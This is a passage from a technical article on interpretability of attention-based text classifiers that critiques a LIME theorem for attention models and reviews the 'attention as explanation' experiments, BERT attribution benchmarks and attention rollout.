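- All exponentiated logits, including those of [UNK], lie between two fixed positive constants c and C.

The theorem also assumes that each word is a single token and, like the simplified limit, that the bandwidth and the number of samples are large.

Under the last assumption, no weight exceeds C/(c T_max), so no word can keep a large share of the attention as the window grows. Actual weights are far from uniform. In the example sentence from the 2025 slides, "great" has a weight of 0.16, about 41 times the uniform weight of 1/256. The ratio C/c must therefore be large for a trained network, which makes the guarantee weak.

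### How the proof works

Every position of a shortened review holds either the original word or [UNK], and the output is a ratio of two random sums,

f = Σ W_t U_t / Σ W_t,

where W_t is w_t or w′_t, and U_t is u_t or u′_t, depending on whether the word at position t survived. The filler positions after the end of the review use the same embedding as [UNK], and LIME never changes them. The simplified limit requires the average of this ratio over the removals, given that a particular word survives. Averages of ratios rarely have a closed form, so Lopardo and colleagues replace the average of the ratio by the ratio of the averages.

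This step is safe when the denominator barely fluctuates. Let X be the term of one token, W_t U_t, and Y the denominator. X is bounded and Y lies between c T_max and C T_max. A lemma in the appendix then bounds the error by

C Var(Y) / (c³ T_max³) + C² √Var(Y) / (c² T_max²).

The last step is to bound the variance of the denominator Y. Once the number s of removed words is fixed, Y is a sum over a random subset, and a second lemma gives its exact variance in terms of the spread of the differences w_t − w′_t across words. This variance is at most of order T_max, so the error for one token is at most of order T_max^(−3/2), which is smaller than the token's term, of order 1/T_max.

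Replacing the random sums with their averages simplifies the calculation. Let x be the share of the other words that LIME removed. The average denominator is (1 − x)G + xG′, where G is the sum of the exponentiated logits for the full review and G′ is the same sum for a text made up entirely of [UNK]. A word's own term averages w_t u_t when that word is certain to be kept, and (1 − x) w_t u_t + x w′_t u′_t when some other word is. These averages differ by x (w_t u_t − w′_t u′_t), so a word gets a coefficient of zero if its replacement has the same product of weight and score.

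It remains to average over s. Lopardo and colleagues approximate the sum over s by an integral over x from 0 to 1:

β_t ≈ 3 (w_t u_t − w′_t u′_t) ∫₀¹ x / [(1 − x)G + xG′] dx.

Since G and G′ share all filler positions, they differ only by a term of order T, which is small compared with T_max. The denominator is therefore almost constant, the integral is close to 1/(2G), and dividing by G turns exponentiated logits into attention weights. This produces the factor 3/2.

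### The factor should be 1

One can test the theorem's constant on a network with equal logits at all positions, which the assumptions allow. Every position then has weight 1/T_max, for words and [UNK] alike, and replacing [UNK] with the word at position t changes the output by exactly (u_t − u′_t)/T_max, whatever the rest of the text. The classifier is therefore additive in the presence of words. A least-squares fit recovers an additive model exactly, for any bandwidth, so the word's coefficient must be (u_t − u′_t)/T_max. The theorem gives 1.5 times this value. The ridge penalty cannot explain the gap, since it shrinks coefficients by less than 1% at the default settings. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves the corresponding result for tabular data, where LIME without its usual binning of values recovers the coefficients of a linear function in the limit of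 many samples.

The error comes from the average over s. LIME draws s uniformly, and the appendix gives every value of s the weight 1/d. But the average runs over texts in which a particular word survived, and a word is more likely to survive when LIME removes few words. The correct weight of s is

P(s | word kept) = 2(d − s) / (d(d − 1)).

With three words, for example, one word is missing in 2/3 of the texts that keep "great" and two are missing in 1/3 of them, while the appendix would give both cases weight 1/3. For long texts, the sum over s becomes an integral with the extra factor 2(1 − x), and the average removed share changes from ∫ x dx = 1/2 to

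∫₀¹ 2x(1 − x) dx = 1/3.

Three times 1/3 is 1, which agrees with the equal-logit network. Mardaoui and Garreau used the correct weights in their earlier paper, which studies a linear model on word frequencies rescaled to a vector of length 1. They find that each coefficient is about 1.36 times the word's contribution. The excess over 1 is real in that case, because removing some words raises the rescaled frequencies of the others.

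The attention formula appears to have no published correction, and Lopardo and colleagues still give the factor as 3/2 in their 2025 slides. The correction to 1 was therefore calculated from the sampling scheme, not taken from the literature. It divides every coefficient by 3/2, so the signs and the ranking of the words stay the same.

The error term printed in the theorem also needs a correction. It is the larger of T_max^(2−ε) and T_max^(3/2), which is at least 4,096 at 256 positions, while the coefficients are of order 1/256. The appendix derives errors of order T_max^(−3/2) and T_max^(ε−2), so the exponents in the theorem have the wrong sign, and the error term should be the larger of these two negative powers. The slides omit the error term.

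Even with the right signs, the error is not small in practice. For a coefficient of order 1/T_max, an error of T_max^(ε−2) is a relative error of order T_max^(ε−1) = T/T_max, the share of the window that the review fills. For a review of 99 tokens in a window of 256, this is 0.39, ignoring constants.

### A missing term

A network in which all scores equal 1, including those of [UNK] and the filler, outputs 1 for every text, so LIME gives every word a coefficient of 0, as Mardaoui and Garreau prove for constant models. The formula gives α_t − α′_t, with or without the factor 3/2, which is nonzero when a word receives more attention than [UNK]. This error is as large as the coefficients the formula is supposed to predict.

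The proof in the appendix omits a term when it moves from one token to the whole review. A word's presence changes the softmax denominator, which rescales the terms of all other tokens. The effect on each of them is of order T_max^(−2), which the proof rightly neglects as smaller than T_max^(−3/2). But the output is a sum over T_max tokens, and the proof does not account for these effects adding up to order 1/T_max, the same order as the main term.

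One can find the missing term without the simplified limit. Let N and D be the numerator and denominator of the output for the text made up of [UNK]. If z_t is 1 for words that survive and 0 for the others, the output on any shortened review is

f(z) = [N + Σ z_t (w_t u_t − w′_t u′_t)] / [D + Σ z_t (w_t − w′_t)].

When the review is much shorter than the window, the two sums over words are small compared with D, so one can expand the ratio to first order:

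f(z) ≈ N/D + Σ z_t [w_t (u_t − f) − w′_t (u′_t − f)] / D.

Here f can be the output on the full review or on the text of [UNK], because to this order it makes no difference. The right-hand side is additive in the z_t, so the regression returns its coefficients. In terms of attention weights,

β_t ≈ α_t (u_t − f) − α′_t (u′_t − f) = (α_t u_t − α′_t u′_t) − f (α_t − α′_t).

The first bracket is the formula of Lopardo and colleagues with a factor of 1, and the rest is the missing term. This term vanishes if the word and [UNK] receive the same attention weight, or if the output is close to 0. For the network with constant output, the term makes the coefficient 0, which is correct.

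The simplified limit wrongly subtracts the average over all words from each coefficient, so its coefficients sum to zero for every model. For example, an additive model in which each of d words adds 1/d has a true coefficient of 1/d for every word, but the simplified limit gives 0. Mardaoui and Garreau state that their simplification holds up to terms of order 1/d. Errors of that size are harmless for a model that depends on a few words, but not for one that spreads its output over hundreds. The spurious average does not affect the attention formula because it would enter through the terms of the other words, which the proof drops. Dropping those terms also removes the real effect on the denominator.

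The missing term can change an attribution's sign as well as its size. For example, a positive review might have f = 1 and contain a mildly positive word with α = 0.02 and u = 0.5, while [UNK] has α′ = 0.004 and a score of 0. The word's direct contribution is 0.01, the printed formula gives 0.015, and the corrected formula gives 0.02 × (−0.5) + 0.004 = −0.006. The corrected value is negative because the word is less positive than the rest of the review and takes attention weight away from it.

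The corrected expression differs from the effect of replacing a single word with [UNK] in the full review only in its denominator, which hardly changes. In this regime, LIME therefore uses 5,000 queries per review to estimate numbers that can be computed from one forward pass and the logits and scores of [UNK]. The queries are still necessary for a classifier whose structure is unknown.

### What the replacement token does

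LIME coefficients depend on the score of [UNK], as do the effects of replacing a single word. In the network with equal logits, raising the score of [UNK] by δ lowers every coefficient by δ/T_max. The coefficients of words with strong scores keep their signs, but the sign of a nearly neutral word's coefficient depends on whether [UNK] scores above or below that word.

Lopardo and colleagues similarly call for choosing the replacement embedding carefully, noting that a coefficient is close to zero whenever the word and [UNK] have similar products of attention and value. Their network has an advantage over most because it pads short reviews with the same embedding it uses for [UNK]. It has therefore seen this embedding in every training review shorter than 256 tokens, but only after the end of the text.

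They also describe LIME's explanation as approximately an affine transformation of the attention weights, that is, a multiple of the weight plus a constant. This is correct for one token whose score stays fixed. But the multiple is the token score, or u_t − f in the corrected version, which differs between the words of a review. Two words with the same attention weight can therefore have coefficients of opposite sign, so LIME's coefficients need not correlate with attention.

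When a word's score is zero, the printed formula reduces to −1.5 α′_t u′_t, which does not depend on the word's attention weight. The corrected formula also contains the term −f α_t, which is the dilution that the leave-one-out effect measures.

### The test on film reviews

Lopardo and colleagues compared the formula with the official LIME implementation on their six-head IMDB classifier. They had trained the classifier for ten epochs and kept 25,000 reviews for testing.

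For one negative review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words, they ran LIME five times at its default settings and plotted the spread of the coefficients together with the formula's predictions. They describe the match as very good. The ten words in the plot include "awful", "amazing", "nothing" and "sequel". The review violates the assumption of distinct tokens, as most reviews do, and it fills 39% of the window. (The slides describe the same plot with 99 distinct words.)

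They then measured the error on each review in the full test set as the Euclidean distance between LIME's coefficient vector and the vector the formula predicts. The average distance was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219.

The error of 0.808 is hard to judge without the norm of LIME's own vector, which is the error a formula would have if it predicted 0 for every word. Lopardo and colleagues don't report that norm. Spread evenly over 71 words, the error is about 0.10 per word. The plot's axis runs from −1.5 to 1.0, so an error of this size would be minor for the strongest words but could exceed the coefficients of most of the others. The plot shows only ten words of one review, so it doesn't settle how large the error is relative to the coefficients.

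The wrong constant alone could produce an error of this size. If the formula were perfect except for the factor 3/2, its error would be half the length of LIME's vector. An average error of 0.808 would then correspond to an average vector length of about 1.6, which is plausible given the axis of the plot. But predictions that are 50% too large should be visible in a plot, and Lopardo and colleagues saw a good match. The missing term may hide part of the discrepancy. In a negative review, f is below 0, so the term −f (α_t − α′_t) is positive for words that get more attention than [UNK]. It would move LIME's coefficient closer to the printed value for "amazing" and further from it for "awful".

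A better test would report the error relative to the length of LIME's vector and compare three predictions on the same reviews: the printed formula, the same formula with a factor of 1, and the version that includes the missing term. Lopardo and colleagues have published their code, including a script for the large-scale LIME comparison, so this test would require few changes to it.

By default, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. Lopardo and colleagues assume distinct tokens, but they conjecture that their result still holds with repeated words if no word makes up a large part of the review. They note that it must fail for a review made up of two groups of identical tokens. Removing one word there changes a large part of the denominator, so the average of the ratio is no longer close to the ratio of the averages. LIME can also treat every occurrence as a separate word. They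 point out that the distinct-token assumption then holds automatically, and this setting is a natural choice for this classifier, which gives the same word different embeddings at different positions.

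## Experiments on attention as explanation, read through the formulas

The dispute over attention as explanation began in 2019, and most of its early experiments used text classifiers with a recurrent encoder below the attention layer. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that read the text in opposite directions and produce one vector, the hidden state, for each position. The classifier takes an attention-weighted average of the hidden states and applies a linear layer, so f = Σ α_t u_t still holds exactly. But t now refers to a hidden state, so the score u_t depends on the whole text instead of one word.

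The formulas are exact when an experimenter changes the attention weights and leaves the hidden states alone. If the experimenter instead deletes a word or differentiates with respect to it, the formulas hold only for models without an encoder, because otherwise the change passes through the encoder.

### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out effects

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM models for text classification, question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on a gradient and one based on how much the predicted probabilities changed when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for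 reversed ones. They also tested a simpler encoder that applies a linear layer and a ReLU to each word separately.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
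| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

(The ranges cover the two classes.)

Their gradient measure is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the input entry that marks which word is present, with attention held fixed. By the chain rule, this derivative is gradient times input. For a single attention head without an encoder, the measure is |α_t u_t|, up to a factor that all words share. The simple encoder has the same form if its linear layer has no bias, and the experiment then compares α_t with α_t |u_t|.

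Both rankings include the factor α_t, which produces some correlation by itself. If weights and scores are independent and the logarithms of α_t and |u_t| are normally distributed with the same spread, Kendall's τ is 0.5. The values of 0.65 to 0.81 for the simple encoder are higher, so either the scores vary less than the weights or words with large weights also tend to have large scores.

In the three-token example, τ between the attention weights and the sizes of the direct contributions is 1/3, because the two rankings disagree only on the order of "food" and "slow". The leave-one-out effects, ranked by size, give the same order as the direct contributions, so τ between those two is 1. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern on most of their datasets, where gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other much better than with attention. All three sets of numbers in the example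 are exact, but the attention weights rank the tokens differently because they don't include the token score.

With a BiLSTM, a word also affects the hidden states at other positions. The gradient for word t becomes a sum over all hidden states r, each weighted by α_r, and the word's own weight α_t appears in only one of the terms. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing explained why the correlations were so much lower than for the simple encoder. They also acknowledged that Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including the many pairs in which neither word matters, and that this noise could lower the correlations. But noise alone would not explain why the correlations were so much higher for the simple encoder.

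### Permuted and adversarial weights

Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the predicted probability. This change was small for many texts, even when one weight had been large. For a negative film review with a predicted probability of 0.01, the median change was 0.006.

The formula explains when this happens. Over all permutations of the weights, the average output is the plain mean ū of the scores, and the variance is

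1/(T − 1) × Σ (α_t − 1/T)² × Σ (u_t − ū)².

Permuting the attention weights hardly changes the output if the weights or the scores are nearly equal. In the three-token example, the output ranges from −1.1 to 0.4 across the six permutations because the scores are far apart. When large weights can be shuffled without much effect, the hidden states probably have similar scores. Bastings and Filippova cite a finding by Mohankumar and colleagues that an LSTM's hidden states are very similar to one another. Training the states to be more diverse made it easier to change decisions by removing the states with the largest attention weights.

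The sigmoid, which converts f to a probability, also hides some of the change. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.016 corresponds to an increase in f of about 0.5. The same increase in f would raise a probability of 0.5 by 0.12.

The diabetes data are an exception that fits this explanation. The task is to decide from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has diabetes. For positive cases, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are strong evidence for the diagnosis. The hidden states near those words would have very different scores from the rest.

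Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the predicted probability by at most 0.01 in classification. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap. For many texts, the divergence was close to this maximum.

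The earlier identifiability argument applies here, so a head has plenty of room for such weights. The tolerance allows even more of them when the prediction is confident. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) shows a review with a predicted probability above 0.998 for which the adversarial search put all the attention on one arbitrary word. With a tolerance of 0.01, putting all the attention on any hidden state with a score above about 4.4 keeps the prediction close enough.

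### Removing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. This is the masking operation behind the leave-one-out formula, applied to hidden states. They used four datasets with five or ten classes, and tested both "flat" models, which attend over all words, and hierarchical models, which attend first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They tested only the last attention layer.

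Removing the state with the largest weight almost always changed the output distribution more than removing a random state. But the two changes were often nearly the same size, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The leave-one-out effect, α_j (u_j − f₋ⱼ), is small for a large weight if the remaining states have an average score close to u_j. The condition for changing the decision is stricter still. For two classes and f > 0, the remaining output is (f − α_j u_j)/(1 − α_j), which is negative only if

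α_j u_j > f.

Removing one state can flip the decision only if that state's direct contribution exceeds the whole output. "Great" meets this condition in the three-token example, since 1.0 > 0.4. In a text with ten sentences that all favour the same class, no sentence can meet it, however large its weight. With more than two classes, the condition applies to the margin between the predicted class and each rival, and a state's score is the difference between its scores for those two classes. Serrano and Smith also suggest that the evidence is often spread over the document.

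They then removed states one after another until the decision changed, ordering the states in four ways: by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. For every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking were at least 1.6 times as numerous as the texts where it needed more. The product was often slightly better than the gradient.

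This agrees with the earlier formula, in which the gradient with respect to an attention weight gives the missing token score. With several classes, the gradient is proportional to the state's average score margin over the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities. The product of the attention weight and its gradient therefore approximates the state's contribution to the margin.

Serrano and Smith regarded the smallest set of states whose removal changes the decision as the ideal reference, but considered that finding it would take too much computation because the number of subsets grows exponentially. For their last layer, however, one can find it by sorting. Removing a set of states changes the decision in favour of a given rival exactly when their contributions add up to more than the total margin over that rival. For each rival, one therefore removes states in order of contribution,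 largest first, until the sum exceeds the margin, and then keeps the smallest set found across rivals. If the final layer has an offset, one first adds it to every score. For two classes and no offset, the product ranking already gives this order. An exact reference was therefore available for judging all four rankings.

The results depended heavily on the encoder. Flat models with recurrent encoders often lost most of their states before the decision changed. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with the two words on either side, the decision changed much sooner. Without an encoder, it changed sooner still, and attention ranked the states about as well as the gradient did, or better. The models without encoders were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words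 over many hidden states. In the formula, many states then have scores of the same sign, and nearly all of them must be removed to change the decision.

### Adversaries trained end to end

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Jain and Wallace conceded that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention parameters, and that several explanations might be plausible.

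In one test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether a task needs attention at all by training BiLSTM classifiers with all attention weights fixed at 1/T. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped the two news datasets from the later tests. A model with equal weights still has direct contributions, u_t/T, so it still makes sense to ask which words mattered, even when the attention weights cannot show this.

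In another test, they took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them in a small network that processes each word on its own. This network computes Σ α_t u_t with scores that depend only on the word, as in the one-head classifier, but its weights come from outside the network. The table shows its F1 scores with different weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
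| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the small network on every task, so they tend to select positions with informative words. They may also carry other information, because the BiLSTM processes the whole text before computing them.

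The last row uses weights from an adversary, a complete second BiLSTM classifier trained end to end to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. Such models were not hard to find. On IMDB, one adversary reached an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original, with an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights. On the diabetes task, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they found that the text-by-text search had greatly exaggerated the effect.

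In the small network, the IMDB adversary's weights did worse than equal weights (0.700 against 0.863). Presumably the adversary's encoder moved the evidence to the positions the adversary attends to, where the words are uninformative. Training the adversary changes u_t as well as α_t, so it and the original model reach nearly the same f through different direct contributions. The adversary's existence therefore does not show that the original weights describe the original model incorrectly.

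Later results suggest that such adversaries depend on the task and the encoder. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that, on question answering and natural language inference, the same training method failed to produce different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that adversarial attention is harder to find if the model is also trained to predict masked words. That objective should tie each hidden state more closely to its own word, leaving the encoder less freedom to move evidence between positions.

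### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova drew a different lesson from the dispute, that developers should use saliency methods instead of attention. They think attention saves little compute or effort, because most saliency methods need at most one additional backward pass, and the gradient takes one line of code. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could use the gradients directly.

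The argument is strongest for models with an encoder, because the attention weights don't show how the encoder mixed the words. In the one-head classifier, the weights leave out only the token score, which the forward pass already computes. Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods but no particular one, and in the three-token example, gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out each give "great" a different number. Each method measures something different about the same output, so the differences are not errors.

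### Testing the sign

Rankings by size, as in the correlation experiments, don't show whether a word supports the prediction. The faithfulness violation test of Liu and colleagues, introduced earlier, removes the top-ranked token to check its sign. They average the results over all models and datasets separately for models with a single attention layer, including LSTM and CNN text classifiers, and for two transformers that answer questions about images. The table gives the share of violations, so lower is better.

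| Method | Single attention layer | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention times its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In the transformers, raw attention was barely better than chance and gradient times input was worse. The best method there, which combines attention and its gradients across all layers, still failed in 21.2% of cases. Violations also became more frequent when Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to their text classifiers.

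Four standard faithfulness measures, such as the drop in confidence after removing the top-ranked tokens, gave similar values for explanations with and without violations. These measures average over many tokens, so an error in the top token's sign hardly affects them.

The leave-one-out formula shows what the test measures in a single head when removal means masking. Suppose f is positive and the model predicts the positive class. Removing token j raises f exactly when u_j < f. A raw attention weight is always positive, so it fails the test whenever the token with the largest weight scores below the output. A direct contribution can fail too. If "fine" has weight 0.9 and score 1, and "great" has weight 0.1 and score 2, the output is 1.1. "Fine" contributes 0.9 of that, but removing it raises the output to 2. The test counts this as a violation even though 0.9 is exactly the term for "fine"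 in the sum. Interpreting a failure therefore also requires checking whether the method is meant to predict the effect of removal.

### Comparisons on BERT classifiers from 2025 and 2026

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compared twelve attribution methods, including their own, on BERT classifiers for four sentiment datasets. They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. If a method is good, the drop should be large when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first and small when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first. The table shows five of the methods. AttCAT and Contrast-CAT combine the network's internal vectors with their gradients and with attention weights, and TransAtt combines attention gradients with relevance propagation.

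| Method | Amazon, highest first | Amazon, lowest first | IMDB, highest first | IMDB, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.424 | 0.133 | 0.335 | 0.158 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.054 | 0.707 | 0.075 | 0.709 |
| TransAtt | 0.461 | 0.089 | 0.458 | 0.061 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.078 | 0.644 | 0.119 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.058 | 0.738 | 0.047 |

Attention times its gradient had the fewest violations among the methods in the previous table, but here it is close to last. Removing its lowest-scoring tokens first causes a very large drop, whereas an uninformative method would cause similar drops in both directions, so its ranking is informative but reversed. Reversing the sign of all its scores would swap the two columns. It would then narrowly beat Contrast-CAT on Amazon (0.707 against 0.703) and come second among these five methods on IMDB. A reversed sign in the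 implementation, for example from differentiating a loss instead of the class score, would explain the pattern, though Han and colleagues don't discuss it. If so, this is an error in one method's calculation, unlike the disagreements over "food" and "fine".

Part of Contrast-CAT's lead comes from selecting its attribution maps with almost the same measure that the benchmark uses. It computes up to 30 maps per text, each relative to a different reference text that the model confidently assigns to another class. It then removes the top-ranked tokens of each map in turn, measures the drop in probability, and averages only the maps with the largest drops.

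Han and colleagues also checked whether the rankings change with the class being explained. For raw attention and attention rollout, the rank correlation between classes was 1.00 on all four datasets. This follows from the formula, because the weights are the same for every class and only the scores differ.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead evaluates explanations by how well they match the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. Its method, ExpNet, is a small network that predicts these marks from 24 attention weights per token, the weights in both directions between the token and [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three tasks. On SST-2 film-review sentences it scored 0.398, compared with 0.327 for raw attention, 0.347 for LIME and 0.287 for integrated gradients.

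ExpNet does not use the value vectors or the final layer, so it cannot compute token scores or determine whether a word counted for or against the prediction. It can still outperform other methods on agreement with annotators, usually called plausibility, because that measure does not require this information. If a classifier relied on an irrelevant word, a correct attribution would highlight that word and score lower. On CoLA, which in this test consists of ungrammatical sentences, marking words at random scored 0.387, higher than all twelve established methods (0.323 to 0.356), although the confidence intervals of most of them (about ±0.055) include the random score. These scores are weak evidence about whether those methods describe BERT correctly.

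## Residual connections and stacked layers with attention held fixed

The BERT classifiers in these comparisons have twelve layers with residual connections, while the formulas so far describe one layer without them. Lopardo and colleagues remark that their analysis adapts easily to residual connections because vector addition is linear. This is correct for a single layer with a [CLS] read-out.

### One layer with a residual connection

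The residual connection adds the read-out token's own embedding to the output of the attention layer, and the final linear layer reads the sum. The classifier's output becomes

f = c₀ + Σ α_t u_t, where c₀ = W_ℓ e_CLS.

(If the head's output is shorter than the embedding, another matrix first maps it to the embedding's length, and u_t includes that matrix.) Since [CLS] has the same embedding in every review, c₀ is a constant and doesn't help tell reviews apart, which may be why Lopardo and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried the residual connection.

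Let h = Σ α_t u_t be the part of the output that comes from attention. The earlier formulas for the words hold with h in place of f. For example, the derivative with respect to a logit is α_t (u_t − h), and the leave-one-out effect is α_j (u_j − h) / (1 − α_j). The direct contributions now add up to f − c₀. If c₀ is 1 in the three-token example, the output is 1.4, and deleting "food" still has an effect of −0.17. Using f = 1.4 in the old formula would incorrectly give −0.6.

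Because the attention weights sum to 1, one can also write f = Σ α_t (u_t + c₀), which spreads the constant over the words. Their contributions are then 1.5, 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to the full output of 1.4. But "food" gets 0.3 only because it receives attention. The network adds c₀ whatever the review contains, so it makes more sense to credit the constant to [CLS].

The residual connection matters more in GPT-2-type classifiers, which read the last token's vector. The offset is now W_ℓ e_n, where e_n is the last token's embedding, so it changes from text to text. The last token also supplies the query, which is used to compute every attention weight. With the weights held fixed, the last token contributes W_ℓ e_n + α_n u_n, and the contributions of all the tokens add up to f.

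Suppose that "slow" is the read-out token of "great food slow", that its query produces the usual weights, and that its offset is −1. The output is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6. Deleting "slow" makes "food" the read-out token, with its own offset and query. If that offset is 0 and the new query gives "great" and "food" weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the output is 0.4 and the effect of "slow" is −1.0. With the original query, the deletion would raise the attention part from 0.4 to 1.25 and remove the offset, so the leave-one-out formula gives an effect of −1.85. The formula remains exact under masking for all other tokens, because removing them doesn't change the query.

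### Two layers and four kinds of path

In a stack of layers, the second layer reads vectors that the first has already changed, so one needs the attention weights of every position and not only those of the read-out token. Let A₁[r,t] be the weight that position r gives to position t in the first layer, and A₂[r,t] the same for the second. Let M₁ and M₂ be the value-to-output maps, the matrices that turn the vector at an attended position into what the layer adds. Each layer has one head here, with no MLP or normalisation. The first layer changes the vector at position r from e_r to

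e_r + Σ_t A₁[r,t] M₁ e_t,

and the second layer does the same to the results. If one treats all the attention weights as constants, these steps are linear, and multiplying out the output at the read-out position c gives

f = W_ℓ e_c + Σ_t A₁[c,t] W_ℓ M₁ e_t + Σ_t A₂[c,t] W_ℓ M₂ e_t + Σ_t (A₂A₁)[c,t] W_ℓ M₂M₁ e_t.

The matrix product (A₂A₁)[c,t] sums A₂[c,r] A₁[r,t] over all intermediate positions r. The four terms correspond to four kinds of path: through the residual connections only, through the first attention layer alone, through the second alone, and through both. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this path expansion to analyze small attention-only language models.

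A token's contribution is now the sum of separate scores for each kind of path, W_ℓ M₁ e_t, W_ℓ M₂ e_t and W_ℓ M₂M₁ e_t, so a single u_t no longer describes it. At each layer, a path either goes through attention or skips it, so L layers give 2^L kinds of path. BERT-base has 12 layers and therefore 4,096 kinds, or about 2.3 × 10^13 if one also distinguishes its 12 heads per layer. The totals can be computed without listing the paths. With the attention weights detached, the output is a linear function of the embeddings, so one backward pass and a product of gradient and input give every token's contribution. In BERT itself, the MLPs and normalisation steps prevent this simple expansion.

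The three-token example extends to two layers. "Great", "food" and "slow" start with 2, 0 and −3 in the one coordinate that the final layer uses, and [CLS] starts with 0. The other coordinates determine the attention weights. In the first layer, every position attends to the three words with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the second, [CLS] attends to them with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. As before, [CLS] receives no attention. The first layer adds its weighted average, so M₁ = 1, and the second subtracts its own, so M₂ = −1.

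| Token | Layer 1 alone | Layer 2 alone | Both layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| slow | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.1 |

The residual-only path contributes 0, and the output is 1.1. Running the layers in order gives the same result. After the first layer, [CLS] has the value 0.4 and the words have the values 2.4, 0.4 and −2.6. The second layer averages the words to −0.7 and subtracts this from 0.4, which gives 1.1. "Great" counts against the positive prediction because its contributions through the first layer alone and through both layers cancel, leaving only its negative contribution through the second layer alone.

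The totals are complete, but they are effects of an unusual intervention. Each one is the change in output from setting a token's embedding to zero while every attention weight in both layers keeps its value. No shorter text produces this, because deleting a word makes each softmax share its weight among the others. If one masks each word in both layers and leaves all other logits unchanged, the effects are:

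| Token | Path total | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| great | −0.4 | −0.78 |
| food | 0 | −0.47 |
| slow | 1.5 | 1.90 |

"Food" again contributes nothing itself but takes attention weight from words that do. The effects in a trained network are more complicated, because removing a word in the first layer also changes the queries and keys of the second.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout predates the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues and uses only the attention weights. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and found that the raw attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. In those upper layers, each position's vector mixes information from many words, so a weight on position t gives little information about word t. They therefore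 traced the weights back to the input.

They average each layer's weights over its heads and allow for the residual connection by mixing the resulting matrix A_k with the identity matrix I:

Â_k = 0.5 A_k + 0.5 I.

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout matrix R = Â_L ··· Â₁. Its row for the read-out token has one non-negative entry for each input token, and these entries sum to 1. Expanding the product gives the same 2^L kinds of path as before, each with a factor of 1/2^L.

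Abnar and Zuidema derive the equal mixture by writing a layer's output as (A_k + I) times its input. This already sets the value-to-output map to the identity. If that is correct in every layer, each layer multiplies the matrix of token vectors by 2Â_k, and therefore

f = 2^L Σ_t R[c,t] W_ℓ e_t.

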